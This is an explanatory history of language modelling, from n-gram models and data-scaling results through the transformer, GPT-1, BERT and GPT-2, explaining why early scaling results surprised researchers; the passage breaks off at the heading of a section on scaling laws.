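# The surprise of early scaling results: why large language models worked better than expected and how that shaped expectations

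## Language models before 2018 and what was expected of them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. Engineers have used such programs since the 1970s, mostly as hidden parts of speech recognisers and, later, translation systems. Between 2018 and 2020 researchers, chiefly at OpenAI, trained a new type of language model on large amounts of web text and found that it could do many tasks they had not trained it to do, such as summarising articles, translating sentences and answering questions. The largest version could also do some arithmetic. Larger versions did most of this better than smaller ones, and the improvement continued past the sizes at which many researchers expected it to stop. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who followed the work closely, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3, the OpenAI model of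 May 2020, surprised most people, himself included, because such a large increase in size did not bring diminishing or negative returns.

People who call the early scaling results surprising may mean that prediction error kept falling as researchers enlarged the models, the data and the computing budget, that particular abilities came with the lower error, or that it all happened so soon. Someone could have been right about one of these and badly wrong about another. An engineer in 2007 who had seen translation scores rise with every doubling of the data could have expected the error to keep falling without imagining that a program for guessing words would write working code. Someone persuaded by the old argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding it could have expected the abilities but thought they were fifty years away.

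### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the words "the cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a fairly high one for "mat", a lower one for "sofa" and almost zero for "of". The probabilities add up to one. To produce text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, which a translation system can use to choose the more natural of two candidate sentences.

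Researchers score a model on text it did not train on, by checking how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose the next three tokens of a passage received probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average is 1.386. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386, or 4. On average the model did as well as one that had narrowed each choice down to four equally likely tokens. Some researchers prefer base-2 logarithms. The three terms are then 1, 2 and 3 bits, with an average of 2 bits, and the perplexity is still 2², or 4.

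A perfect forecast would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1, but no model can achieve this because people's writing is not fully predictable. A model that gives a probability of zero to a token that turns up has an infinite loss. Because the loss is logarithmic, equal reductions in loss produce equal percentage reductions in perplexity. Lowering the loss by 0.1 reduces perplexity by a little under 10%, whether it started at 200 or at 20. The loss is an average over every token, including commas, so it does not show which predictions improved. This is one reason for treating the question about abilities separately from the question about error.

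A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. As the training program for a neural network works through the text, it repeatedly measures the loss and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. It does this many millions of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations involved. It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so training a network ten times as large on ten times as much text takes roughly a hundred times as much compute.

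Next-token prediction does not require anyone to label data, because the text itself contains the right answer at every position. Researchers now use it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on examples of a particular task, such as film reviews that people have marked as favourable or unfavourable. Before 2018, most language systems learned mainly from labelled examples of the one task they performed.

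### Models that counted

For decades the standard language model contained no neural network at all. It was a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often that word followed the preceding n − 1 words in its training text. For a model of three-word sequences (a trigram model) the basic estimate of the chance that word w follows the words u and v is

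P(w | u v) = count(u v w) / count(u v).

Joshua Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* illustrates the main difficulty with estimating probabilities from word counts. Suppose the training text contains "party on" twenty times, followed once by "Stan". Dividing the counts gives "Stan" a probability of one in twenty, which is probably far too high for a word that appeared there once. If "party on Tuesday" never occurs, "Tuesday" gets a probability of zero, and a speech recogniser that uses these estimates will never transcribe the phrase, however clearly it is spoken. Researchers therefore developed many smoothing methods, which take a little probability from sequences that occur in the text and give it to sequences that don't, usually based on the counts for shorter sequences.

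Word sequences missing from a text always outnumber those that appear in it. Deniz Yuret pointed out in a blog post, *using google as language model* (2006), that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10 billion pairs and 10^15 triples. He combined Google's counts for sequences of up to six words into a single model and measured how much each extra word of context helped. The perplexities below are converted from his figures in bits.

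| Longest sequence counted | Bits per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 13.73 | about 13,600 |
| 2 words | 9.31 | 634 |
| 3 words | 8.96 | 497 |
| 4 words | 8.58 | 384 |
| 5 words | 8.55 | 374 |
| 6 words | 8.53 | 371 |

Nearly all of the benefit of context comes from the first few words. Yuret also noted that the best published trigram models got below 7 bits with only 10 million words of training text. He suspected that the news stories used in that work were easier to predict and that Google's counts were unreliable, so his figures are better evidence for the value of context than for the value of training on web text.

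Counting also treats each sequence of words separately, a limit that a longer table does not remove. A thousand occurrences of "party on Tuesday" add nothing to the estimate for "celebration on Wednesday", because the table does not record that the words are similar. And because an n-gram model predicts from only the last few words, it cannot keep track of who is speaking or what the paragraph is about.

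For the jobs engineers gave them, these models were good enough. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, a history of the n-gram period written with an eye to the present one, describe how translation systems used them. To translate a foreign sentence x, a system looked for the English sentence y that maximised

Pr(y) × Pr(x | y).

The first factor, the language model, measures only whether y is plausible English, so engineers could train it on any English text. The second factor, the translation model, measures how well y matches the foreign sentence, and engineers had to estimate it from existing translations, which are scarce. The language model was therefore the easier part to enlarge. Because it measured only plausibility, it served as a component that ranked other programs' suggestions, and Saphra and colleagues remark that it was rarely a product in its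 own right.

### What more text bought

Researchers still cite Banko and Brill's experiment on this subject, reported in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). The two worked at Microsoft Research and wanted a better grammar checker. Better learning methods or more sophisticated features would have been expensive to develop, so they first tried giving existing methods far more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle", for which any well-edited text supplies the right answers for free.

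They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before, and trained four learning methods on larger and larger samples of it. One method used only the word before and the word after. The test set was a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which they had kept out of the training text. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, up to the full billion words. At a million words, the size most of the field was using, none of the methods was close to levelling off. For "then" and "than", accuracy went from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, which removes about two thirds of the errors. For "among" and "between", it went from 81.8% to 90.2%.

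Some apparent gains from better methods shrank as the training text grew. Letting several learners vote improved results when the training text was very small, added little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy at the largest sizes. Banko and Brill proposed that the field put more effort into building larger annotated collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. They acknowledged that very few problems come with answers that need no human annotation. When they let their classifiers label additional text, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% with a hundred million words but fell back to 95.9% with five hundred million. Next-token prediction also needs no human annotation, and is in effect their task with the whole vocabulary as the set of confusable words. Their paper discusses only grammar checking and similar tasks.

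Others doubted that more data would be enough. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested whether a billion words were enough even to estimate how often each word occurs. The estimates converged for many words but never did for some, and Curran and Osborne concluded that researchers still had to pay attention to statistical modelling. This is a fair warning about counting, but it doesn't contradict the Microsoft learning curves.

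The most dramatic results came from translation. In 2005 Franz Och, who had joined Google the year before, gave a workshop talk in which he showed a chart plotting his system's accuracy against the number of words it was trained on. The last point represented a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* includes a co-author's memory of the talk, in which the audience was visibly shaken and doctoral students wondered whether their unfinished dissertations still had a point.

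In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat, Och and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models of English on text collections of different sizes and compared how well an Arabic-to-English system translated with each model. The largest collection had about two trillion tokens, and the largest model contained about 300 billion n-grams. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with human translations. Each doubling of the news text added about half a BLEU point, while each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15. Careful smoothing required too much computation at this scale, so they used a cruder rule called "stupid backoff". When a sequence was missing from the model, the rule used the frequency of a shorter sequence multiplied by a constant. As the data grew, the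 quality of translations made with this rule came close to that of the careful method.

Speech recognition showed a similar pattern. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) describes n-gram models that Google engineers trained on 230 billion words of typed queries for spoken web search. Perplexity fell from 190 to 108 as the engineers enlarged the n-gram table. By 2018, people who built language models had been relying for ten years on the idea that more data and bigger models reduce prediction error.

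Drawing on this experience, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira told their colleagues to gather data instead of trying to write elegant theories of language. Their essay, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (March 2009), compared the million-word Brown Corpus with a collection Google had released in 2006, which contained counts of word sequences from a trillion words of text. The Google collection was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences and had no grammatical annotation. They judged that its size outweighed these flaws, and that simple models with a lot of data invariably beat more elaborate models with less. They also saw signs that some methods work well only once they have enough data. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions, using the same algorithm.

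The essay partly anticipated later views about data, but it presented the benefit of scale as a very good memory. It called memorisation "a good policy if you have a lot of training data", described translation systems as mostly large tables of memorised phrases, and suggested that for many tasks a billion or so examples amount to an almost complete list of the cases that matter, making general rules unnecessary. On that view, more data makes up for a lack of generalisation. The models of 2018 to 2020 surprised people because they seemed to generalise.

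### Why few people extrapolated to general ability

One reason for the modest expectations was that gains that grow with the logarithm of the data require ever more data for each further improvement. At half a BLEU point per doubling, five more points take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much news text. At 0.15 points per doubling, the same gain takes about thirty-three doublings of web text, a factor of around ten billion, and Brants and colleagues had started from two trillion tokens. Anyone who did this calculation would have expected n-gram translation to improve slowly for as long as the text and the money lasted, with no startling results. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers about the history of the field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), and one recalled that earlier attempts at scale had brought only diminishing returns.

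The calculation was correct for the systems it described, but it concerned only BLEU points and had no bearing on whether a better language model could do something new. Hardly anyone was in a position to ask that question because of how the field organised its work. The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed dated this way of working to the 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods replaced hand-written rules and shared benchmarks replaced live demonstrations. One of them said that "the climb started" after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences. The field spent about twenty years improving its scores at labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. From 2001, the American defence research agency DARPA, which paid for much of the work, wanted to see the metrics every year.

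Under this arrangement, each task had its own data, score and system. A program that labelled nouns could not translate, and researchers did not see this as a defect. Halevy and colleagues took the division for granted when they explained why speech recognition and translation had done best. People transcribe and translate every day, so large numbers of examples already exist. Parsing sentences is not everyday work, so experts had to be paid to make examples, and they disagreed with one another. Progress on a task was therefore expected to depend on the supply of examples for that task. This way of thinking left no room for a model that might learn dozens of tasks from ordinary text, without examples prepared for any of them.

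Some researchers were also convinced that machines would need built-in linguistic structure to get much further. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, surveyed attempts to improve on the early models and argued for combining linguistic theories with data. Engineers tried this, and it often helped. *First Tragedy, then Parse* recounts how translation researchers used linguistic structure to improve results when they had little data. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* (2021), which covers translation evaluations from 2006 and 2007, describes using models of grammatical dependencies alongside n-grams from up to a trillion words of web text. Together they raised BLEU by up to 1.6 points. Doubling the amount of news text typically added half a point, so this gain was equivalent to about three doublings.

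Results on small data were a poor guide to results on large data. Saphra and colleagues write that Google tested the promising methods at industrial scale, but that its statistical translation system was still a phrase-based lookup table at the end of its life. They judge that the work of that period left no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics. Even so, the belief that structure was necessary persisted. Writing about GPT-3, Branwen still described a general assumption that abilities like those he was seeing require complicated architectures and fancy algorithms, and he thought this assumption drove much of the research in the field.

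### The expectation that large models would overfit

Students of machine learning also learned a reason to distrust large models. If ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line, a line drawn through them will miss most of them by a little. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten exactly, but it will swing up and down between them. It will usually predict an eleventh measurement worse than the line does, because it has fitted the noise. Having low error on the training data but high error on other data is called overfitting.

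The usual formal account starts from an identity. For a quantity that a model predicts with squared error, the expected error on new data splits into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction across many possible training sets. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next. Noise is whatever no model could predict. The straight line has little variance, but some bias if the truth is slightly curved. The polynomial has little bias and a lot of variance. On this account, bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more flexible, so the error on new data first drops and then climbs in a U shape, and the practitioner's job is to find the level of flexibility that minimizes this error.

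*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) lists seven textbooks that teach this tradeoff, including the standard works by Hastie and colleagues (2001), Bishop (2006) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). Bishop's description of "very flexible models having low bias and high variance" is typical. The idea's application to neural networks owed much to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. A reader of these books would expect that a network with far more parameters than it needs would memorise its training data and generalise badly.

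The bias-variance decomposition is correct, but it does not imply that test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), which calls for corrections to the textbooks, points out that splitting the error into parts does not mean one part must rise when another falls. The evidence for such a trade-off came from particular families of methods, and teachers had applied it to all of them. By 2019, experiments were accumulating in which greatly oversized networks generalised well, and later attempts to explain why larger models kept improving draw on these results.

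It is hard to judge how much this doctrine held back language modelling. Read strictly, it concerns the size of a model relative to its data, and the field had plenty of text. Enlarging the network and the training text together is consistent with the doctrine, and a network that passes over each sentence only once or twice has little opportunity to memorise it. People who worked with web text had also stopped worrying about overfitting some time before. Halevy and colleagues told readers "worried about the curse of dimensionality and overfitting" that a decade of experiments suggested that discarding rare events is almost always a mistake, because events that are individually rare make up much of the web. The doctrine probably made size look like a risk to manage, and it gave nobody a reason to build a very large network just to see what would happen.

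### The parallel with the present, and where it ends

The two periods are closely alike in some ways. Saphra and colleagues compare Och's 2005 chart with one that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for neural language models, and in both, performance improves steadily as the training data multiplies. The amounts of text are also similar, since two trillion tokens was still a respectable training set for a large model in 2023. The mood among doctoral students was similar to that at Och's talk eighteen years earlier. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, one observer reported a social media feed full of doctoral students in an existential crisis.

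They draw some comfort from how the earlier crisis ended. For several years after Google Translate appeared, large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, thanks largely to KenLM, an efficient program for building n-gram models, and to a decade of cheaper computers. They infer that gaps in scale between companies and universities are temporary. One case is weak evidence for that, and they concede that the newer models' computing needs have been growing much faster than hardware improves.

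Neural language models quickly replaced n-gram models in translation, where growth in data had not brought smooth, continued progress. Neural language models had existed since at least 2003, and a translation system used one in 2006, but they were not widely used until graphics processors made large networks practical. A neural model represents each word as a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists, so what the model learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Wednesday", which was not possible with an n-gram model's table of counts. A prize-winning paper in 2014 changed the field's attitude, neural systems swept the annual translation competitions within about two years, and Google Translate switched to a neural system in 2016.

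Khayrallah and Koehn's slides for *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reproduce a chart comparing phrase-based and neural translation for English and Spanish as the translated training text grows from 0.4 million to 385.7 million words. With the least text, the phrase-based system scores 16.4 BLEU and the neural system 1.6, which is too low to be useful. The two score about the same at around 15 million words. With the most text, the phrase-based system reaches 28.6 and the neural system 31.1, slightly ahead even of a phrase-based system with an extra language model trained on two billion words. A researcher who compared the methods only on small collections would have rejected the one that did better with more data. Someone who forecast the future of translation by extending the phrase-based curve would have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated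 it, because neural translation replaced the phrase-based method.

The parallel does not extend to new abilities. Over twelve years, larger n-gram models improved translation and reduced errors in speech recognition, but none turned out to be able to do a task it had not been built for. The early neural translators, which learned from pairs of sentences, also did only the task they were built for. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models today, came out of the same work on translation. Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

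## GPT-1, BERT and GPT-2: what training on web text produced, 2017 to 2019

The transformer began as a way to train translation systems faster. Most neural translators before it were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a numerical summary of it at each word. Each update needs the result of the previous one, so training cannot process all the words of a sentence at once. Information from the first word also has to survive every update in between to affect the last. Engineers had already added attention, which gives the network direct access to particular earlier words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which uses attention without recurrence.

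### The transformer and its cool reception

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the key of every token in the passage, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer's output for the token is the average of all the values under those weights. In "the nurse thanked the driver because he had waited", a trained layer might put a large weight on "driver" when it processes "he". With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k numbers in each key, the calculation is

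Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V.

Dividing the attention scores by √d_k keeps long key vectors from making them so large that training stalls. Attention connects any two words in a passage in a single step, and a graphics processor can process all positions at once. In the half of the network that generates the translation, a mask hides later positions so that each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, as a language model requires.

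Vaswani and colleagues trained Transformers with 65 million and 213 million parameters on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and, separately, on 36 million English-French pairs. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, the larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on German, two points above the best earlier combination of several models. The smaller one also beat that combination, using about a twenty-third of the computation. In a comparison of design variants, they noted in passing that, "as expected, bigger models are better". They planned to apply the design to images, audio and video, and did not suggest that it might lead to a general-purpose language model.

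Years later Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about this period, and several remembered being unimpressed by the transformer. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, tell a workshop that the design owed little to any insight about language. The audience concluded that it was "all just hacks". R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a team that considered looking into transformers but decided they would not last. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of how to process language, but says he had not realised that the wrong model could do amazing things with enough data. His student Nazneen Rajani, however, remembers their reading group discussing it as a possible turning point.

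These accounts are memories, and hindsight tends to make memories neater. But the scepticism fits the field's long-standing belief in linguistic structure, and it was a reasonable response to the evidence. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented a translation system that scored better than earlier ones and took less computation to train. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who overlooked the paper at the time, still finds it so understated that he doubts anyone could have foreseen its effect from reading it.

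### A unit that tracked sentiment

Two months before the transformer appeared, OpenAI published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which used the older recurrent design. Radford and his colleagues suspected that networks trained on raw text did worse at classifying sentences than networks trained on labelled examples because they were too small and had learned from the wrong kind of text. One well-known system, for example, was trained on novels and then tested on reviews of consumer goods. So they trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters in total. Training made a single pass through the text and took a month on four graphics processors.

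They then ran labelled film reviews through the network, recorded the values of its 4,096 units after each one, and fitted a simple linear classifier to those values. The classifier was 91.8% accurate on a standard test of whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. The previous record, set by a combination of 30 models, was 90.2%. The classifier matched that record with 232 labelled examples, where the earlier models had used 6,920. A single unit held almost all of the information about whether a review was favourable. On a different set of film reviews, that unit alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews, respectively.

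The network was trained without sentiment labels. Radford and his co-authors thought it likely that the sentiment unit arose because a reviewer's mood helps predict their next words, though they called the question open. In OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they wrote that they were "very surprised" and believed the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next.

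Their own tests provided only thin evidence for that generalisation. The unit they found tracked opinion, and they had chosen training text full of opinions. On reviews of restaurants and other businesses, increasing the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a linear classifier using counts of word sequences eventually did slightly better. On sentences from picture descriptions, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", the network did clearly worse than older methods. Radford and colleagues concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a model to represent things its training text did not contain, and suggested a larger model and a wider mix of text. OpenAI followed both suggestions in its next two language models.

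### One pretrained model for many tasks

In 2015, three years before GPT-1, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google trained a network on plain text and then fine-tuned it on a labelled task. ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, showed in 2018 that fine-tuning one recurrent language model could produce record results on a variety of document classification datasets. Later that year, OpenAI presented GPT-1 as an extension of ULMFiT that used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and handled a much broader range of tasks.

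In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model now called GPT-1, a transformer with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters. They trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them adventure, fantasy and romance, because books contain long stretches of continuous text. The collection was about five gigabytes, and training took a month on eight graphics processors. The researchers trained the network on the full collection a hundred times, which risks overfitting according to textbooks, and used standard precautions such as switching off random parts of the network during training.

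To fine-tune GPT-1, OpenAI's researchers turned each task into a single string of tokens. To judge whether one sentence followed from another, they joined the two with a dividing mark, fed the string to the network and trained one small extra layer to predict the answer. For a multiple-choice question, they made one string per answer and compared the scores. The rest of the network's design stayed the same, whereas earlier systems had needed a new architecture for each task. Three passes over the labelled examples were usually enough.

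GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tasks, often beating systems designed for the specific task. It raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story, and from 53.3% to 59.0% on questions from English exams in Chinese schools. It fell short on one of the smallest datasets, with 2,490 examples, where it scored 56.0% against an earlier system's 61.7%. When the researchers skipped pretraining and trained the same transformer directly on the labelled tasks, the average score dropped from 74.7 to 59.9. When they kept pretraining but replaced the transformer with a recurrent network, it dropped to 69.1. The recurrent network had only one layer, which may have exaggerated the transformer's advantage, but even so, pretraining made a much larger difference than the choice of network.

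A less noticed experiment in the same paper led directly to GPT-2. Radford and colleagues guessed that pretraining helped because a model must learn many tasks to predict text well. If so, the model should be able to do some of those tasks before fine-tuning. To test sentiment, they added "very" after a film review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative", a method that was right about 80% of the time. Results on this and other improvised tests rose steadily during pretraining. On multiple-choice reading questions, though, the model still did worse than a simple program that matches words in the question to words in the passage.

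OpenAI pointed out that GPT-1, trained on a few thousand books with a single eight-processor machine, left plenty of room to scale up. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that GPT-1 convinced him about language. A model that predicted text well seemed to be "halfway to everywhere", since it needed only a little fine-tuning to do so many tasks.

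### BERT and the benchmark boom

BERT, which Google released in October 2018, changed most language researchers' minds. It is a transformer that learns by filling in words hidden at random in a passage, using the words on both sides of each gap, whereas GPT-1 predicts each word only from the words before it. Using both sides helps with classifying a sentence or finding an answer in a paragraph, but it makes BERT awkward for writing text. The largest version had about 345 million parameters, three times as many as GPT-1, and researchers fine-tuned it for each task much as they did GPT-1.

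BERT and GPT-1 broke records on many benchmarks, and BERT got most of the attention. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that researchers dropped many projects when BERT came out and that benchmark scores then rose much faster than expected. Researchers responded by building harder benchmarks. Anna Rogers, then a postdoctoral researcher, remembers that her group decided it had to work on BERT because everyone else was.

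Fast progress on benchmarks did not persuade people that size was the cause. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, helped run a public leaderboard and often had to check that a new top score was genuine. He saw more and more entries that used old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Yet he recalls his colleagues assuming that transformers would not get much better than BERT "without new breakthroughs". Bowman now works at Anthropic, which builds very large models, so his memory may favour the view that won. The assumption was understandable because BERT had introduced a new training task, and anyone who credited that task for BERT's success would expect the next advance to need another one.

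### GPT-2 and WebText

OpenAI tried a larger model and broader training text. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that the common practice of training one system per task was a major reason systems broke easily when the data changed. Training on many tasks at once was an obvious remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had combined 10 and 17 tasks. The researchers doubted that anyone could build datasets fast enough to reach the hundreds or thousands that might be needed.

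Their alternative relied on people writing down tasks along with the solutions. For example, a translation can appear in text as a request, an English sentence and a French sentence. A language model is trained to predict the whole sequence, including the French part that a translation model is trained to predict, so a model that predicted every token as well as possible would also predict the French as well as possible. This holds only for an ideal predictor. It was unclear whether real training would get close to that ideal, and in small trials the models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from labelled examples. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would start to infer and perform the tasks it met in its text, because doing so improves prediction.

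To test this, OpenAI's researchers needed text containing as many kinds of task as possible. Existing scrapes of the whole web contained a lot of gibberish, so they used Reddit as a filter. They collected the page behind every outgoing link that had earned at least three "karma", a rough sign that other users found it interesting or funny. They then removed duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, which many test sets draw on. The resulting collection, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

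OpenAI trained four transformers on WebText, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest matched GPT-1 in size and the second matched the largest BERT. Strictly, GPT-2 is the name of the largest. OpenAI did not fine-tune the models for any of the tests. It gave each model some text and looked at what the model predicted next, a method it called zero-shot.

### How well it predicted other people's text

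The first tests measured how well the models predicted text from standard collections. Most of the earlier records came from models trained on the same kind of text as the test, whereas the WebText models were not trained on these collections. The table shows perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank | WikiText-103 | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 65.9 | 37.5 | 75.2 |
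| 345 million | 15.6 | 47.3 | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 40.3 | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2) | 8.6 | 35.8 | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Earlier record | 99.8 | 46.5 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

Every increase in model size improved results on every dataset, and GPT-2 beat the previous record on seven of the eight tested. The exception, One Billion Word, consists of sentences in shuffled order, so a model can't benefit there from having learned to use long passages. The most striking improvement was on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read at least 50 tokens of context. People get the word right over 95% of the time. GPT-2 did so 52.7% of the time, and 63.2% once the researchers barred it from choosing very common words that cannot end a sentence.

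Test passages that also appeared in WebText could have inflated GPT-2's scores, so Radford and colleagues searched WebText for every run of eight words in the test sets. They found an average of 3.2% of them. The test sets overlapped more with their own training sets, by 5.9% on average. Excluding every LAMBADA example with any overlap raised perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7. GPT-2 also predicted unseen WebText pages about as well as the pages it had trained on, so it was not memorising them wholesale. The researchers concluded that even the largest model was still underfitting its data.

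### Tasks it had not trained for

GPT-2's results on other tasks ranged from respectable to nearly worthless. To test reading comprehension, the researchers gave GPT-2 a document, a conversation about the document and a cue for the next answer. It scored 55 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, matching or beating three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. People score 89, and a fine-tuned BERT system came close to that. The researchers found that GPT-2 often used crude shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the document. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, it got 70.7% of 273 questions right. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score at least 92%.

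OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. Internet users write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of something long. GPT-2 produced text that looked like summaries but mixed up details such as how many cars were in a crash. On a standard measure of overlap with human summaries, it averaged 21.4, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked from the article at random and 32.8 for the best specialised system. It was not a useful summariser, but its score fell to 15.0 without "TL;DR:", so the abbreviation changed what the model did even though nobody had trained GPT-2 to respond to it.

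Results on factual questions were similar. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of real search queries. A program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "when", gets 1.0%, and the smallest of the four models did no better. Systems that could look up documents got between 30% and 50%. Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried a hundred of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2 and counted 17 of his answers as correct.

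### Why the French was a surprise

Translation was the only task whose result the researchers called surprising. They gave GPT-2 a prompt containing several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. Later researchers would call this few-shot prompting; the factual questions also came with examples. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Vaswani and colleagues' transformer had scored at least 41 on the same test after training on millions of translated sentences. From French into English, where GPT-2's ability to write English could help, it scored 11.5. That was better than several systems built to learn translation without translated examples, though the best of those scored 33.5.

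These poor scores were interesting because the researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, some 500 times less than was normally used for this kind of research. Most of it was probably fragments inside English pages, such as a politician's remark in French followed by a translation. The researchers had hoped a model would learn from such naturally occurring demonstrations, but they had not expected so few to be enough.

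People drew opposite conclusions from the same score. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), Amodei recalls that the translations were terrible, but he and his colleagues found it "crazy" that the model had picked up the pattern at all and took it as the start of something with no obvious limit. Others, he says, saw a bot that translated really badly. The score could not settle the disagreement because it showed a rudimentary ability but not how fast that ability would improve. The trend across the four models was better evidence for Amodei's view, though four models are a small sample.

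In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it expected further gains from more compute and data, because all these tasks are part of predicting text. The announcement drew more attention for GPT-2's writing, which could stay coherent for a page or more. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI held back the largest version because it was worried about fake news and spam, and released the 117-million-parameter model in February 2019 and the 345-million-parameter model in May. The research paper was more sober and called the model's performance without fine-tuning "far from use-able" in practice.

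### From books to web pages

Amodei attributes GPT-2's range mostly to its training text. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with Patel in early 2026, he said that models up to and including GPT-1 learned from narrow collections, and that getting better at predicting one collection did not carry over well to other text. He said generalisation began only when OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of the web. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a linear regression. The result was "not great", but the model had never seen the list before. He was speaking from memory about seven years later, and he misdates GPT-1 to 2017 and describes the books it was trained on as fan fiction.

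The published results support him in part. The sentiment network had failed on text unlike the reviews it was trained on, as his account would predict. The smallest WebText model was the same size as GPT-1 and beat earlier records on LAMBADA perplexity, WikiText-2 and a test of missing words in children's books, so broad text clearly helped even without a larger network. But GPT-1 had managed some sentiment analysis without fine-tuning after training only on books, so some generalisation was possible without web text. Breadth was not enough either, because the small WebText model could not beat the trivial program at answering questions, while the model thirteen times its size could. OpenAI did not train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on books alone, so its results cannot show how much a larger model would have improved without web text.

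## Scaling laws: how prediction error became forecastable, 2017 to 2022

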